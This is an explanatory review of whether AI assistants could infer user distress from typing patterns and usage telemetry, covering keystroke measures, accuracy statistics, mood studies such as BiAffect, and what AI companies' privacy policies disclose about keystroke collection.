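# Inferring distress from how people type and use AI assistants: accuracy, consent and privacy

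## What digital phenotyping is and what an AI assistant can observe

Digital phenotyping means estimating a person's state or traits from data that their phone or computer produces in ordinary use. In biology, a phenotype is an organism's observable characteristics, as opposed to its genes. Psychiatric researchers coined the term "digital phenotyping" in the mid-2010s, and much of their work concerns mental illness. For example, they look for signs of depression in how far people travel in a day, when they use their phones and how they type.

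Digital phenotyping appeals to companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT because it might detect distress that users don't mention. An assistant that relies only on what people tell it will miss a distressed user who just asks for help with a spreadsheet. Missing that user may be serious, since Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) warn in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that the patients at highest risk are sometimes "the ones who say the least". Using typing rhythm, pauses, corrections and hours of use to find such users raises the questions of whether the evidence supports it and whether the users have agreed to let anyone look at this data.

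Distress here means a current state of psychological suffering, whether or not it is part of a diagnosed disorder. Disclosure means the user's own statement, to the assistant or to another person, that they are distressed. For example, a user who types "I can't stop crying" has disclosed distress. A reader might well guess that a user is distressed if they ask at three in the morning how long people take to get over a divorce, but that user has not disclosed it.

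The usual definition of digital phenotyping is "moment-by-moment quantification of the individual-level human phenotype" (*New dimensions and new tools to realize the potential of RDoC*, 2017; RDoC is a research framework of the US National Institute of Mental Health). Psychiatrists see patients at intervals and have to rely on what patients remember of the time between. Ren, Chi and colleagues give this as the reason for wanting continuous data in their review of 74 studies (*Online Behavioral Digital Phenotyping for Depression*, 2026). They add that such data do not measure depression directly. Someone might infer depression from a record of a phone being unlocked at 4 a.m., but its owner could be caring for a newborn or working a night shift.

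Bogdanova, Cila and colleagues (2025) argue in *Digital Phenotyping as Felt Informatics* that the field misunderstands psychiatric diagnosis by treating it as a problem of missing information that enough standardised data would solve. On the view they criticise, blinking is evidence of autism in the same way that a white-cell count is evidence of infection. They also note that no digital phenotyping application had received medical certification when they wrote. Their objection applies more strongly to software that would diagnose users than to software that would only prompt someone to ask how the user is.

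### Content, telemetry and sensors

Suppose a student opens an assistant on her phone at 2.40 a.m. and asks it to draft an email requesting more time for an essay. The request is *content*, which covers anything she writes, says or uploads. *Interaction telemetry* is the record of how and when she uses the service. It might show that she typed for a minute, deleted most of it and sent one short line. *Device sensors* detect the phone's physical situation. A light sensor, for example, would register a dark room. None of this establishes that she is distressed, since she may just have left the essay late.

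The boundaries are not always clear. In a voice message, the words are content, but the speed and pitch of the speech are closer to telemetry. The sentence she deleted is content she chose not to send, but the number of characters she deleted is telemetry. The distinction still matters because people know they are sharing their words but seldom think about the rest. The words alone can reveal a lot. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that a chat can disclose far more about a person's circumstances than a search query or a form.

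Researchers also distinguish passive data, which a device collects without any effort from the person, from active data, such as questionnaires and mood diaries. Telemetry and most sensor readings are passive.

A research app on a volunteer's phone can record much more than an AI assistant can. Ren and colleagues sorted the behaviour in their 74 studies into calls, text messages, screen use, app use and keystrokes. They excluded location, message content and bodily measurements as different kinds of evidence. The company behind an assistant ordinarily has no record of a user's calls or total screen time, but it does have a record of sessions in its own app and could also record the user's typing there.

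OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) contains a fairly full list of the data the company receives from ChatGPT users. Content includes prompts, files, images, audio and video. Log and usage data include the date and time of each request, the features a person uses, the actions they take and their time zone. The company works out a general location from the user's IP address, and some features let users share a precise one from GPS. Keystroke timing is not listed by name, but the list includes "how you interact with our Services", and an outsider could not tell from that phrase whether it covers keystroke timing.

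An app or web page can easily record when each key is pressed in its own text box, but the company gets this data only if its engineers have written code to collect and send it. The language model that writes the reply normally receives the finished message, without any record of pauses in the typing. What an assistant can observe therefore depends on what the company's software can collect, and a distress detector would probably be a separate program that analyzes the logs.

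One company, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, did list users' keyboard input patterns and rhythms in its privacy policy as data it collected. It removed the clause after a backlash. Korea JoongAng Daily reported in *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) that DeepSeek said it had never collected such data anywhere and had included the clause prematurely, while still designing the service.

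OpenAI already uses telemetry to estimate whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. The signals listed on its help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, include general topics of conversation and how and when a person uses the account, including the time of day. Its announcement, *Our approach to age prediction*, adds usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. Adults wrongly classified as teenagers can verify their age, but there is no equivalent check for distress.

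### Passing distress, disorder and crisis

"Distressed" covers states that may look quite different in the data. Someone who has just failed an exam may feel wretched for an evening. Depression is a disorder, and its symptoms persist. *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression* (2025), a systematic review, gives median durations of three to six months for a major depressive episode. An acute crisis, in which a person may be close to harming themselves, can develop within hours in people with or without a psychiatric history.

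These time scales limit what any one detector could pick up. Software that averages a user's typing over a month might detect the onset of depression, but it would detect the crisis weeks too late. It would also miss the stress of the exam, though that may not matter. Software that reacts to a single bad night would be faster, but it would also react to the student's essay deadline. Depression would be even harder to detect in a user who already had it when they opened the account, because their behaviour might not change.

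### How studies decide who is distressed

To test a detector, researchers need to know which participants were in fact distressed, and the easy way to find out is to ask them. Ren and colleagues found that the most common self-report instrument was the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire), used in 31 of the 74 studies. It asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had each of nine problems: low mood, loss of interest or pleasure, disturbed sleep, fatigue, changes in appetite, low self-esteem, trouble concentrating, unusual slowness or restlessness, and suicidal thoughts. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total of 0 to 27. Mild depression starts at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20.

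Some researchers use the full range of scores. *A flexible module-based cognitive behavioral therapy for gaming disorder*, a trial protocol, schedules the questionnaire five times during the trial and tracks changes in the total score. Others use a cut-off to classify people as depressed or not. A common cut-off is 10, but *Factors Influencing the Level of Depression and Anxiety of Community-Dwelling Patients*, a study of people with schizophrenia in China, used 5. A person who scores 7 would therefore be classified as depressed in that study but not under the cut-off of 10.

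The PHQ-9 total can also hide suicidal thoughts. Someone who thinks of suicide nearly every day but reports no other symptoms scores 3, below the threshold even for mild depression. Someone who has poor sleep, no energy, no appetite and trouble concentrating nearly every day scores 12. A detector that predicts PHQ-9 totals well might therefore be of little use in a crisis.

Clinicians can assess a patient with a structured interview or a rating scale. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks set questions tied to the official criteria for each disorder. Ren and colleagues list several such interviews, including the Mini-International Neuropsychiatric Interview and the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM Disorders (the DSM is the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual). On a rating scale, the clinician scores the severity of the patient's symptoms. An interview lets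 the clinician ask follow-up questions and form their own view of the patient's account, but it takes too much professional time for researchers to repeat it every week for thousands of people.

Both methods rely on people disclosing their symptoms, which is a particular weakness for this subject. A volunteer who fills in a PHQ-9 honestly has told a researcher about their symptoms, if nobody else. The users a silent detector is meant to find may have told nobody, and some would presumably play down their symptoms on a questionnaire or in an interview too. A study can wrongly classify these people as healthy or never recruit them.

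### How to read an accuracy figure

The PHQ-9 can serve as an example of a detector, judged against a clinician's interview. A flag is any output that marks a person or a conversation for some action. The PHQ-9's *sensitivity* is the share of depressed people it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of people without depression it leaves unflagged. Compared with interviews by mental health professionals, a cut-off of 10 had a sensitivity and specificity of 88% each for major depression. Those figures give the following result for 1,000 people, 100 of whom are depressed.

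| | Flagged (10 or more) | Not flagged (below 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Not depressed | 108 | 792 | 900 |
| Total | 196 | 804 | 1,000 |

The questionnaire correctly flags 88 of the 100 depressed people, but it also wrongly flags 108 (12%) of the 900 who aren't depressed. Its *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged people who have the condition, is therefore 88 out of 196, or 45%.

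The positive predictive value depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of people who have the condition in the period considered. If only 50 of the 1,000 were depressed, the same questionnaire with the same cut-off would flag 44 people correctly and 114 wrongly, and the positive predictive value would fall to 28%. The same arithmetic applies to a detector of distress.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide when most people are well. In the table, 880 of 1,000 verdicts are correct, or 88%, but a detector that never flagged anybody would score 90%.

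Most detectors that run on telemetry produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which it counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more distressed people but also flags more people who are not distressed. Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the *AUC*, or "area under the curve", where the curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false flags as the threshold changes. The AUC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen distressed person a higher score than a randomly chosen person who is not distressed. With 100 distressed people and 900 others, there are 90,000 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.8 means that the detector ranks 72,000 of them correctly, ignoring ties. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so a detector can have a respectable AUC even if most of its flags are wrong.

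### Comparing people and comparing days

If researchers time the typing of 500 people and find that the slower typists report more symptoms, they have found a *between-person association*, a link found by comparing different people. If they follow one woman for three months and find that she types more slowly on her worse days, they have found a *within-person association*. This could hold for her even if slow typists in general were no unhappier than fast ones. A man who has always typed with two fingers may be content. A quick typist can also slow down a lot in a depressive episode and still be faster than most people.

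The same difficulty arises with sleep. *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression* cites group studies in which the length of sleep predicted depressive states, but also work on individuals in which the causal direction between sleep and depression varied from person to person. The paper argues that most research has identified risk factors for groups, which do little to help a particular patient manage the illness.

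An assistant could use a within-person association only if the company has enough of the user's past behaviour to form a *personal baseline*, against which a week of slow typing or lost sleep would stand out. A long-standing account might provide one. New users and those who have not logged in have no baseline, so the detector would have to compare them with strangers. A shared account is arguably worse, because a change in typing may only mean that someone else is typing.

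## How typing becomes data, and why distress might show in it

To compare someone's typing with a baseline, a program must first turn it into numbers. Each time a key goes down or comes up, the device can log which key it was, which way it moved and the time in milliseconds. Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, logged students' questions to a chatbot in this form. The usual timing measures are all differences between these times.

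### From key presses to features

*Dwell time* is how long someone holds a key down, and *interkey delay* is the time from pressing one key to pressing the next. Some researchers also measure the time from releasing one key to pressing or releasing the next, but this adds little. In *Tapping into truth*, Braund, Bal and colleagues (2025) found that interkey delay and three similar measures all correlated above 0.9 in a sample of Australian adolescents, so they analysed only interkey delay and dwell time. The adolescents' typical dwell time was 79 ms and their typical interkey delay was 221 ms.

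Suppose someone types five letters, pressing the keys at 0, 180, 400, 1,900 and 2,080 ms. The four delays between key presses are 180, 220, 1,500 and 180 ms.

| Measure | How to calculate it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Median delay (speed) | Middle value of the sorted delays | 200 ms |
| Mean delay | Sum of the delays ÷ number of delays | 520 ms |
| 95th percentile (pauses) | Smallest delay that at least 95% of the delays do not exceed | 1,500 ms |
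| Standard deviation (variability) | Square root of the mean squared distance from the mean | 566 ms |
| Median absolute deviation (variability) | Median distance of the delays from their median | 20 ms |
| Backspace rate | Backspaces ÷ all key presses | 0 |
| Autocorrect rate | Words the software changed ÷ words typed | 0 |

The mean is a poor summary here because the person typed fast and stopped once, so none of the four delays is close to 520 ms. Someone who pressed a key exactly every 520 ms would have the same mean and finish at the same moment, but their median would be 520 ms instead of 200 ms.

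Speed and pausing therefore need separate measures. If the one long pause doubles to 3,000 ms, the mean rises to 895 ms and the median stays at 200 ms. If the pause stays the same but the other three delays each grow by half, the median rises to 300 ms and the 95th percentile doesn't change. The mean rises in both cases, so a detector that used only the mean could not distinguish a person who was typing more slowly from one who had stopped to look something up.

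The long pause in the example also accounts for most of the standard deviation, which would fall from 566 ms to 19 ms without it. The pause has little effect on the median absolute deviation, another measure of variability, which therefore describes how even the rest of the typing is.

Researchers also have to decide when a pause is so long that the person has stopped typing. Ross, Demos and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic smartphone keyboard typing reflects processing speed and executive function*, excluded pauses longer than eight seconds. That limit makes little difference to a median, but it can change a 95th percentile a lot.

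Corrections are hard to interpret because they depend on both how many mistakes people make and how many they notice. A tired or distracted person will probably make more mistakes but may notice fewer of them. *A Review on Smartphone Keystroke Dynamics as a Digital Biomarker* (Nguyen, Leow and Ajilore, 2023) describes a study of people with multiple sclerosis in which more backspacing and more autocorrection were associated with better cognitive functioning. This is probably because people with milder symptoms were monitoring what they typed. The two rates also affect each other, since people don't need to backspace over a typo that the phone has fixed.

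### Why distress might change typing

Depression slows some people's movement, speech and thought, which psychiatrists call psychomotor slowing. It makes others agitated and unable to keep still. Braund and colleagues predicted that slowing would lengthen the delays in typing and that agitation would make them more erratic.

Another proposed cause is weaker attention and cognitive control, the ability to adjust one's actions as circumstances change. Nguyen and colleagues point out that typing a message on a phone takes attention, language, working memory and fine movement at once, and that cognitive deficits show up on neuropsychological tests in both depression and bipolar disorder. If typing depends on these abilities, it should get worse when they do.

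Ross and colleagues found some direct evidence for that step, though in a very small sample. They gave 19 people, 11 of them with bipolar disorder, a phone to use as their main one for eight weeks. For part of that time, the participants took a short test on it twice a day, connecting circles in order while alternating between numbers and letters. People who typed more slowly also took longer on the test. Each person also tended to take longer when they had been typing more slowly than usual, but this within-person association was only about a sixth as strong as the one between people. An assistant that compared people's typing with their own baseline would be relying on this weaker association.

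Poor sleep is the third possible explanation. It is common in depression, and it slows reactions and impairs attention, which could mean slower typing, more errors and more pauses. But even here the direction is uncertain. Braund and colleagues note that mild sleep loss can temporarily raise arousal and speed, while severe sleep loss lowers both.

The theory predicts that distress will change how people type, but not that it will change everyone's typing in the same way. One person may slow down while another speeds up, and their average could show no change. These mechanisms are also not unique to distress, so jet lag or a few drinks could affect typing in much the same way.

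### A direct test in 895 adolescents

Most studies compare typing with a total depression score, which leaves the mechanism to guesswork. Braund and colleagues instead compared it with individual symptoms. Pupils aged 13 and 14 at Australian schools filled in the adolescent version of the PHQ-9, then copied a set passage on their phones as fast as they could for 30 seconds. For each typing measure, the researchers fitted a model that included all nine symptoms at once and adjusted for sex, age, handedness and several other variables.

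The researchers expected pupils with worse psychomotor symptoms to type faster and press more keys, because they had found weak signs in an earlier study that adolescents with more depressive symptoms did so. But psychomotor symptoms had no significant association with interkey delay, dwell time, the number of key presses or the use of backspace.

Appetite problems did have an association with typing speed, which nobody had predicted. Each extra point on the appetite question, which is scored from 0 to 3, was associated with about 4.6 more key presses in the 30 seconds, against an average of 97. It was also associated with shorter interkey delays, though this result was barely significant (p = 0.048). These are nearly the same finding, since anyone who types faster presses more keys in 30 seconds. A separate questionnaire on disordered eating gave a similar result. The paper suggests restlessness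 as a possible explanation, because many people with anorexia report a strong urge to move. That would link psychomotor agitation to typing through a different symptom, but the study did not measure movement.

Pupils who had lost more interest or pleasure in things pressed fewer keys, about 2.9 fewer for each point on that measure. Scores on separate insomnia and anxiety questionnaires were not significantly associated with typing speed, so these results don't support the sleep explanation either.

 

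Even with 895 participants, the null result does not refute the psychomotor hypothesis, because one question covers both slowness and restlessness. If slow pupils typed slowly and restless ones typed fast, the two groups would cancel out and the study would find no association, even though the hypothesis was true. The appetite question has the same flaw, since it covers both eating too little and eating too much.

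The typing task is also limited because pupils copied a passage against the clock, which leaves out the pauses people make when they compose their own sentences. Each pupil did it once, so the study has no data on how any one pupil's typing changes over time. Only 1,167 of the 6,388 pupils in the wider project did the task, and those with the least energy may well have skipped it.

In the model, typing speed differed more between boys and girls than between pupils with no appetite problems and those who had them nearly every day. Typing with one hand instead of two made an even bigger difference.

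### What a chat box can record

Ross and colleagues collected their data with a keyboard app that replaced the phone's own and recorded every key press on the phone. For each press, it stored the time and a general category, such as letter, punctuation or backspace. It also stored autocorrections and accepted suggestions, but it did not store the text. By contrast, an AI company by default holds the text of everything a user sends but may have no timing data.

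A chat box also captures much less of a person's typing, because it can only time what they enter there, and much of that is short. Ross and colleagues required at least 20 delays between characters before they would calculate a median. A prompt like "make it shorter" has 14. Even a prompt of 40 characters has only about two delays above the 95th percentile, so a useful measure of pausing would have to combine many messages. Those messages may come from different devices, and a person who moves from a laptop to a phone will probably look slower even if they feel no worse.

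Some messages involve hardly any typing. A user who pastes in a contract and adds "summarise" produces nine key presses and several thousand characters. Dictation produces no key presses, and when a user taps a suggested word, the whole word appears at once. A phone's on-screen keyboard is a separate program that often passes on changes to the text rather than each press and release, so the assistant's app may be unable to measure dwell times.

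People also pause to think. Someone writing to an assistant may stop to reread its last answer, check a figure in another window or work out what to ask. A long pause in the middle of a hard question about tax is normal. A detector would need to take account of the task before treating such a pause as a sign of distress, so it would have to analyse the text as well as the timing of the keystrokes.

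If the app sends only finished messages, the server never receives the delays, the backspaces or the sentences the user deleted, and it can't reconstruct them. Suppose the assistant finishes a reply at 14:02:10 and the user's next message, 60 characters long, arrives at 14:05:40. At 200 ms a key, typing it would take about 12 seconds. The timestamps don't show whether the user spent the other three minutes reading, crying or making tea.

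The server always has the time at which each message arrived. From that, the company can work out the time of day, the gaps between messages, how often someone uses the service and, once it has decided how long a gap marks the end of a session, roughly how long each session lasts. Moonshot's *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026), for the Chinese assistant Kimi, lists access times and conversation IDs.

These coarser signals are more useful for inferring changes in sleep than slowed movement. If a user who used to stop at eleven at night now sends messages at four every morning, the change is visible without key timing. But a gap in the log doesn't show that someone slept, because they may have been awake and using another app.

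### Typing data in experimental chatbots

Park and colleagues have shown that keystrokes can be recorded in a chat interface. They built a web chatbot and asked 40 students to use it for tasks in chemistry, computer science and business. Before getting each answer, the students rated their expertise on the question, from novice to expert. The researchers wanted to pitch the answers at the right level, and were not studying mental health.

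For every word in a question, the software calculated 12 numbers: the mean and standard deviation of dwell time and of four other intervals, the number of backspaces, and typing speed. It also recorded what the student had typed and deleted before the first surviving word. It then put these numbers, as ordinary text, into a prompt for a language model, along with the question and ten earlier questions from the same student that already had expertise ratings. The model needed no special training. A company could use the same method to give its assistant information about a user's hesitations.

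On 1,270 questions, the system's estimates were off by an average of 0.398 of a level on the five-level scale, 66% less than the 1.162 the paper reports for the best of several earlier methods. Without typing data, the same system's error was 0.488, so typing accounts for only 0.09 of the improvement. With typing data alone, the error was 0.790. That isn't much better than calling everybody a novice, which would give an error of about 0.95 because half of the questions came from self-described novices.

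The system also did worse when its ten examples came from other students, because people type so differently. Typing data are therefore less useful for new users, who don't yet have a personal baseline.

ExPerT's prompt instructed the model to treat hesitation over a technical term as a sign that the student didn't know the subject well. A distress detector might treat the same hesitation as a sign of poor concentration. Park and colleagues list fatigue, an unfamiliar keyboard and a change of device as alternative explanations for the patterns they used.

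Sim, Fortuno and Choo (2024) came closer to studying distress in *Towards Understanding Emotions for Engaged Mental Health Conversations*. They want to help the staff of text-based helplines by combining typing patterns with sentiment analysis, which estimates emotion from words. In their first experiment, 31 people watched short videos chosen to provoke different emotions, then discussed them in a chat with a researcher. The software ran on desktop computers without autocorrect.

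Combining typing data with the text improved the results for happiness, surprise, fear and anger, and for how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion was. The average improvement was only 0.007 on the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. For sadness, the results were better with the text alone.

Two of the researchers labelled the emotion in each message by reading it. If a participant felt miserable but wrote something cheerful, they would label the message cheerful, and a typing model that detected the misery would be marked wrong. The experiment therefore couldn't have shown that typing reveals feelings hidden by the text, which is the only reason to analyse typing for users who have not disclosed their distress. The researchers also excluded people with clinical diagnoses such as anxiety, to avoid upsetting them.

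Goodkind (2023) got a more encouraging result in *Predicting Social Dynamics in Interactions Using Keystroke Patterns*. In the study, 196 people chatted in pairs for 16 minutes about films and television, then rated their partner and the conversation. Typing patterns provided information about sentiment and people's opinions of their partners that the words alone did not. Participants reported these opinions themselves, so the ratings didn't depend on what an outsider could read in the messages. However, disliking a chat partner's taste in films is very different from being in distress.

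### What privacy policies say about keystrokes

DeepSeek's policy used to list "keystroke patterns or rhythms" as technical information, according to Tom's Guide's *DeepSeek AI collects your keystrokes and may never delete them*. Officials in France and Ireland were looking into the app while that clause was in force, according to Michigan Public's *International regulators probe how DeepSeek is using data* (2025). Google, Meta and OpenAI did not mention keystrokes in their policies at the time.

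The line disappeared on 14 February 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek, Partial Change in Privacy Policy... Chinese Data Storage Remains Unchanged*. The revised text (DeepSeek, 2025) still let the company improve its technology by "monitoring interactions and usage across your devices", using broad categories such as log information and device and network information. The current version keeps that wording. *DeepSeek*, a guide to the app's settings from the security company Kaspersky, lists the device data the app collects as the type, model and operating system, and doesn't mention keystrokes.

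DeepSeek (2026) now also states that its services are "not designed or intended to process sensitive Personal Data", and gives health and biometric data as examples. A program that estimated users' distress from their typing would be hard to reconcile with that statement.

Moonshot's policy for Kimi covers the phone's list of sensors, clipboard contents when a user pastes something in, and voiceprints for people who use the custom voice feature. Its description of the types of data collected does not mention keystroke timing, though it refers readers to a separate list for details. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* has the same general phrase about interaction as the American one. Users could not be sure from these policies whether any of the companies times their typing, and would have to inspect what the app or web page sends.

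## What studies of typing and mood have found

Much of the research on typing and mood relies on BiAffect, a keyboard app from the University of Illinois Chicago. Ross and colleagues used it to compare typing with cognitive tests. The first study to predict mood from BiAffect data was about bipolar disorder, in which people have episodes of depression and of mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy.

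### BiAffect and Mindstrong

Zulueta, Piscitello and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Mood Disturbance Severity with Mobile Phone Keystroke Metadata*, gave people with bipolar disorder a phone with the study's keyboard installed and asked them to use it as their main phone for eight weeks. Trained staff phoned them weekly to rate their depression and mania on standard scales. Nineteen people joined, but three never activated the app or soon deleted it, and seven more provided less than four weeks of data. That left nine, eight of them women.

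The nine participants pressed 626,641 keys, but the researchers had only 64 weekly ratings to compare them with. For the week before each rating, they calculated seven features, including the average delay between keystrokes, the backspace and autocorrect rates, the number of typing sessions and how much the phone moved. Together the features accounted for 41% of the variance in depression scores. Higher depression scores were associated with longer delays, more autocorrection, more sessions and more movement. The backspace rate was not associated with depression, but people backspaced less when their mania scores were higher.

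Some of the predictions failed. The researchers expected depressed people to type in fewer sessions, because they would be less sociable, but found that they typed in more. They also expected the hours at which people typed to reflect their mood, since both depression and mania disturb sleep. They compared each week's distribution of key presses over the 24 hours with the same person's distribution for the whole study, but the difference between the two was not associated with either depression or mania.

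The 41% measures how well the model fitted the ratings that the researchers used to build it, so it may overstate how well the model would predict new ones. The mania model accounted for 34% of the variance, or 26% after a standard adjustment for the number of features. That adjustment doesn't account for all 64 ratings coming from just nine people. Eight of the nine had rapid cycling, which means at least four mood episodes a year. Most users of an AI assistant would have much smaller changes in mood.

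When this study came out, a company called Mindstrong was already trying to sell the idea. It launched in 2017 and planned to develop a "digital biomarker" of people's mental state from how they typed and scrolled on their phones, Ravindranath (2023) reported for the health news site STAT. Its co-founder Tom Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, ran it for a time. The company raised $160 million, according to Axios' *'Natural consolidator' SonderMind buys Mindstrong assets* (2023).

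At the start of 2023, Mindstrong filed to lay off 128 employees and close its California office, MedTech Dive reported. In March, the mental health care provider SonderMind (2023) announced that it had bought Mindstrong's technology. Olsen reported in *Mindstrong sells tech assets to SonderMind, shuts down operations* that about 20 employees also moved to SonderMind and that the rest of Mindstrong closed.

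Mindstrong's closure is weak evidence about whether the method works, because the company also ran a care business in what Axios called a crowded sector and closed during a steep fall in funding for digital health. But it doesn't seem to have produced a certified test, since Bogdanova and colleagues found in 2025 that no digital phenotyping application had medical certification.

### Backspacing in 128 adults

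In *Digital Phenotypes of Mobile Keyboard Backspace Rates*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) tested one feature, backspace use, in a much larger sample. They thought that people who ruminate (dwell on negative thoughts) might delete and retype more. For up to four weeks, 101 adults with mood disorders, most with major depression, and 27 healthy controls used the BiAffect keyboard, producing 2,948 observations of daily backspace use. A psychiatrist assessed each participant's depression and mania.

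On average, backspaces made up 16.5% of the patients' key presses and 14.5% of the controls'. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

The researchers then assumed that the sample contained several hidden groups, each with its own typical backspace rate, and fitted a mixture model to estimate which group each person most likely belonged to. They settled on three groups.

| Group | Typical backspace rate | Patients | Controls |
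|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11.2% | 34 | 13 |
| Medium | 18.0% | 58 | 14 |
| High | 26.8% | 9 | 0 |

People in the Medium group scored 2.3 points higher for depression than those in the Low group; the patients' average was 7.7. The High group was not significantly more depressed than the Low group, but it had higher mania scores and more insomnia and agitation. A detector that treated more backspacing as a sign of more depression would therefore be inaccurate for the people who backspaced most.

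The results for the High group are very uncertain because it had only nine people. Its members had about 16 times the Low group's odds of elevated mood, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 205. The researchers also chose the three-group model partly because its groups were related to diagnosis, so it is less surprising that they were also related to symptoms.

The groups would distinguish patients from controls poorly. If a program flagged everyone outside the Low group, it would flag 67 of the 101 patients, a sensitivity of 66%, but also 14 of the 27 controls. Its specificity would be 48%, slightly below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

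The mania results also conflict. Using the same keyboard app, Zulueta and colleagues found less backspacing with more mania, while Liu and colleagues found more. Differences between the studies might explain this, since one followed nine people with bipolar disorder from week to week and the other compared people who mostly didn't have it. Both results are plausible, because people in a manic state may monitor themselves less and leave their errors alone, or they may type impulsively and then have to delete it. An engineer couldn't use these explanations to decide whether a detector should treat more backspacing or less as a sign of mania.

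### Following mood from day to day

*Smartphone keyboard dynamics predict affect in suicidal ideation* (Knol, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) studied psychiatric outpatients, all assigned female at birth, who had thought about suicide in the past month. This is a group that a distress detector would particularly need to find. The participants had joined a trial of a hormone treatment, and the study used data from the weeks before treatment began. Every day they answered questions about their mood, thoughts and behaviour, and were encouraged to use BiAffect on their iPhones.

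The researchers reduced the answers from 34 of the daily questions to five components, each a weighted combination of all 34. One represented well-being, one anhedonia (loss of interest or pleasure), and one irritability and trouble with other people. A fourth seemed to reflect a general tendency to give low or high ratings, and the researchers could not interpret the fifth. They then tested whether eight features from the keyboard predicted each component on the same day. The features were typing speed, pauses, variability in speed, autocorrect rate, backspace rate, number of key presses, whether the person held the phone upright and whether it moved while they typed.

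The researchers tested each of eight features against each of five components, making 40 tests. Six passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, while about two would be expected to pass by chance if typing had no connection with mood. To guard against such chance results, the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, multiplying every p-value by 40, and only one association remained significant. People reported more anhedonia on days when their phones moved less while they typed (p = 0.0003 after correction).

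No measure of typing speed, pauses or corrections predicted any component of mood after a Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons. The closest to significance was slower typing on days with more anhedonia, where the p-value rose from 0.013 to 0.52. The Bonferroni correction is strict and can hide real effects, and psychomotor slowing would be expected to slow typing, but this effect would be small even if it were real.

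The movement result lost significance in some of the checks that used only unbroken runs of data. Zulueta and colleagues also found the opposite, more movement with more depression, though they calculated movement differently and bipolar depression can involve agitation. The larger problem for an AI assistant is that measuring movement requires data from the phone's accelerometer, which a chat window does not ordinarily receive.

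Missing data may have hidden some of the worst days. The main analysis covered 1,794 days from 55 people, about half of those who had answered the daily questions. Most of the others had too little keyboard data, in some cases because they disliked the app's autocorrect or needed to type in another language. The researchers also dropped every day with fewer than 750 key presses, roughly 125 words, because typing features measured from so little text would have been unreliable. Someone who felt too low to message anybody would not reach that number, and neither would many people using an assistant normally.

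The study's title could also mislead. The participants had recently had suicidal thoughts, but the researchers predicted components of mood and say it isn't clear how the anhedonia component relates to suicidal thinking.

Carlier, Niemeijer and colleagues (2022), in *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language*, looked for faster changes in an ordinary sample. Sixty Dutch-speaking volunteers, with an average age of 22, rated their emotions up to ten times a day for two weeks. For the 59 with keyboard data, the researchers compared each rating with the person's typing in the half hour before and after it. They measured ratings and typing relative to the person's own averages, so any association was within-person.

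The significant correlations between typing and emotion were between 0.05 and 0.10 in size. People typed fewer characters when they were happier and more when they were angrier, and held keys down for less time when they felt more aroused. Sadness, anxiety and stress did not correlate significantly with any typing measure. When the researchers tested their models on ratings they had set aside, typing accounted for at most 1% of the variance in any emotion.

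What people typed was no more informative than how they typed it, at least when software counted words in categories such as "sad" or "anger". The words people spoke were more informative, accounting for about 10% of the variance in happiness. They came from voice messages that participants could record after each survey about what they had been doing and how it made them feel. The comparison is a little unfair, because the recordings were answers to a question about feelings, while the typing was whatever people happened to be writing. Few of the volunteers had many symptoms of depression, so the findings apply more to ordinary changes in mood than to illness.

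### Pooled accuracy across disorders

These weak results seem to conflict with reviews that report high accuracy for keystroke models. Alfalahi, Khandoker and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline*, reviewed 41 studies and pooled results from 25. The table gives the pooled averages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

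| Condition | Models | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 29 | 0.85 (0.83–0.88) | 86% (82–90) | 83% (79–87) |
| Mild cognitive impairment and early Alzheimer's disease | 10 | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) | 85% (74–96) | 82% (70–94) |
| Psychiatric disorders | 4 | 0.90 (0.82–0.97) | 83% (65–100) | 87% (80–93) |

The psychiatric models have the highest AUC, but there are only four of them, and one has no reported AUC, only accuracy. The interval for their sensitivity is so wide that they might miss anywhere from none to a third of patients. The evidence is much stronger for Parkinson's disease, but that disease directly impairs movement, so this evidence does not guarantee that typing can reveal low mood.

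The review's "psychiatric" category is also broad. Seven of its ten studies concerned bipolar disorder, two concerned sleep, and only one, with 11 patients and 14 controls, concerned depression as such.

Across all the conditions, models did worse in the circumstances an AI company would face. The average AUC was 0.89 when researchers collected typing in a clinic and 0.82 when people typed on their own devices in daily life. It was 0.86 when clinicians established who was ill and 0.78 when participants reported it themselves.

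A more recent review, *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* (Kutcher, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), covers only bipolar disorder. It found 57 studies of passive data from phones, wearables and other sensors. Only four analysed typing, and all four used BiAffect. Two were the studies by Zulueta and colleagues and Liu and colleagues. In the third, people whose typing speed varied more from day to day went on to have more symptoms of depression, but not of mania. The fourth applied a neural network to the same data as the 2018 study and classified bipolar depression with 90% accuracy.

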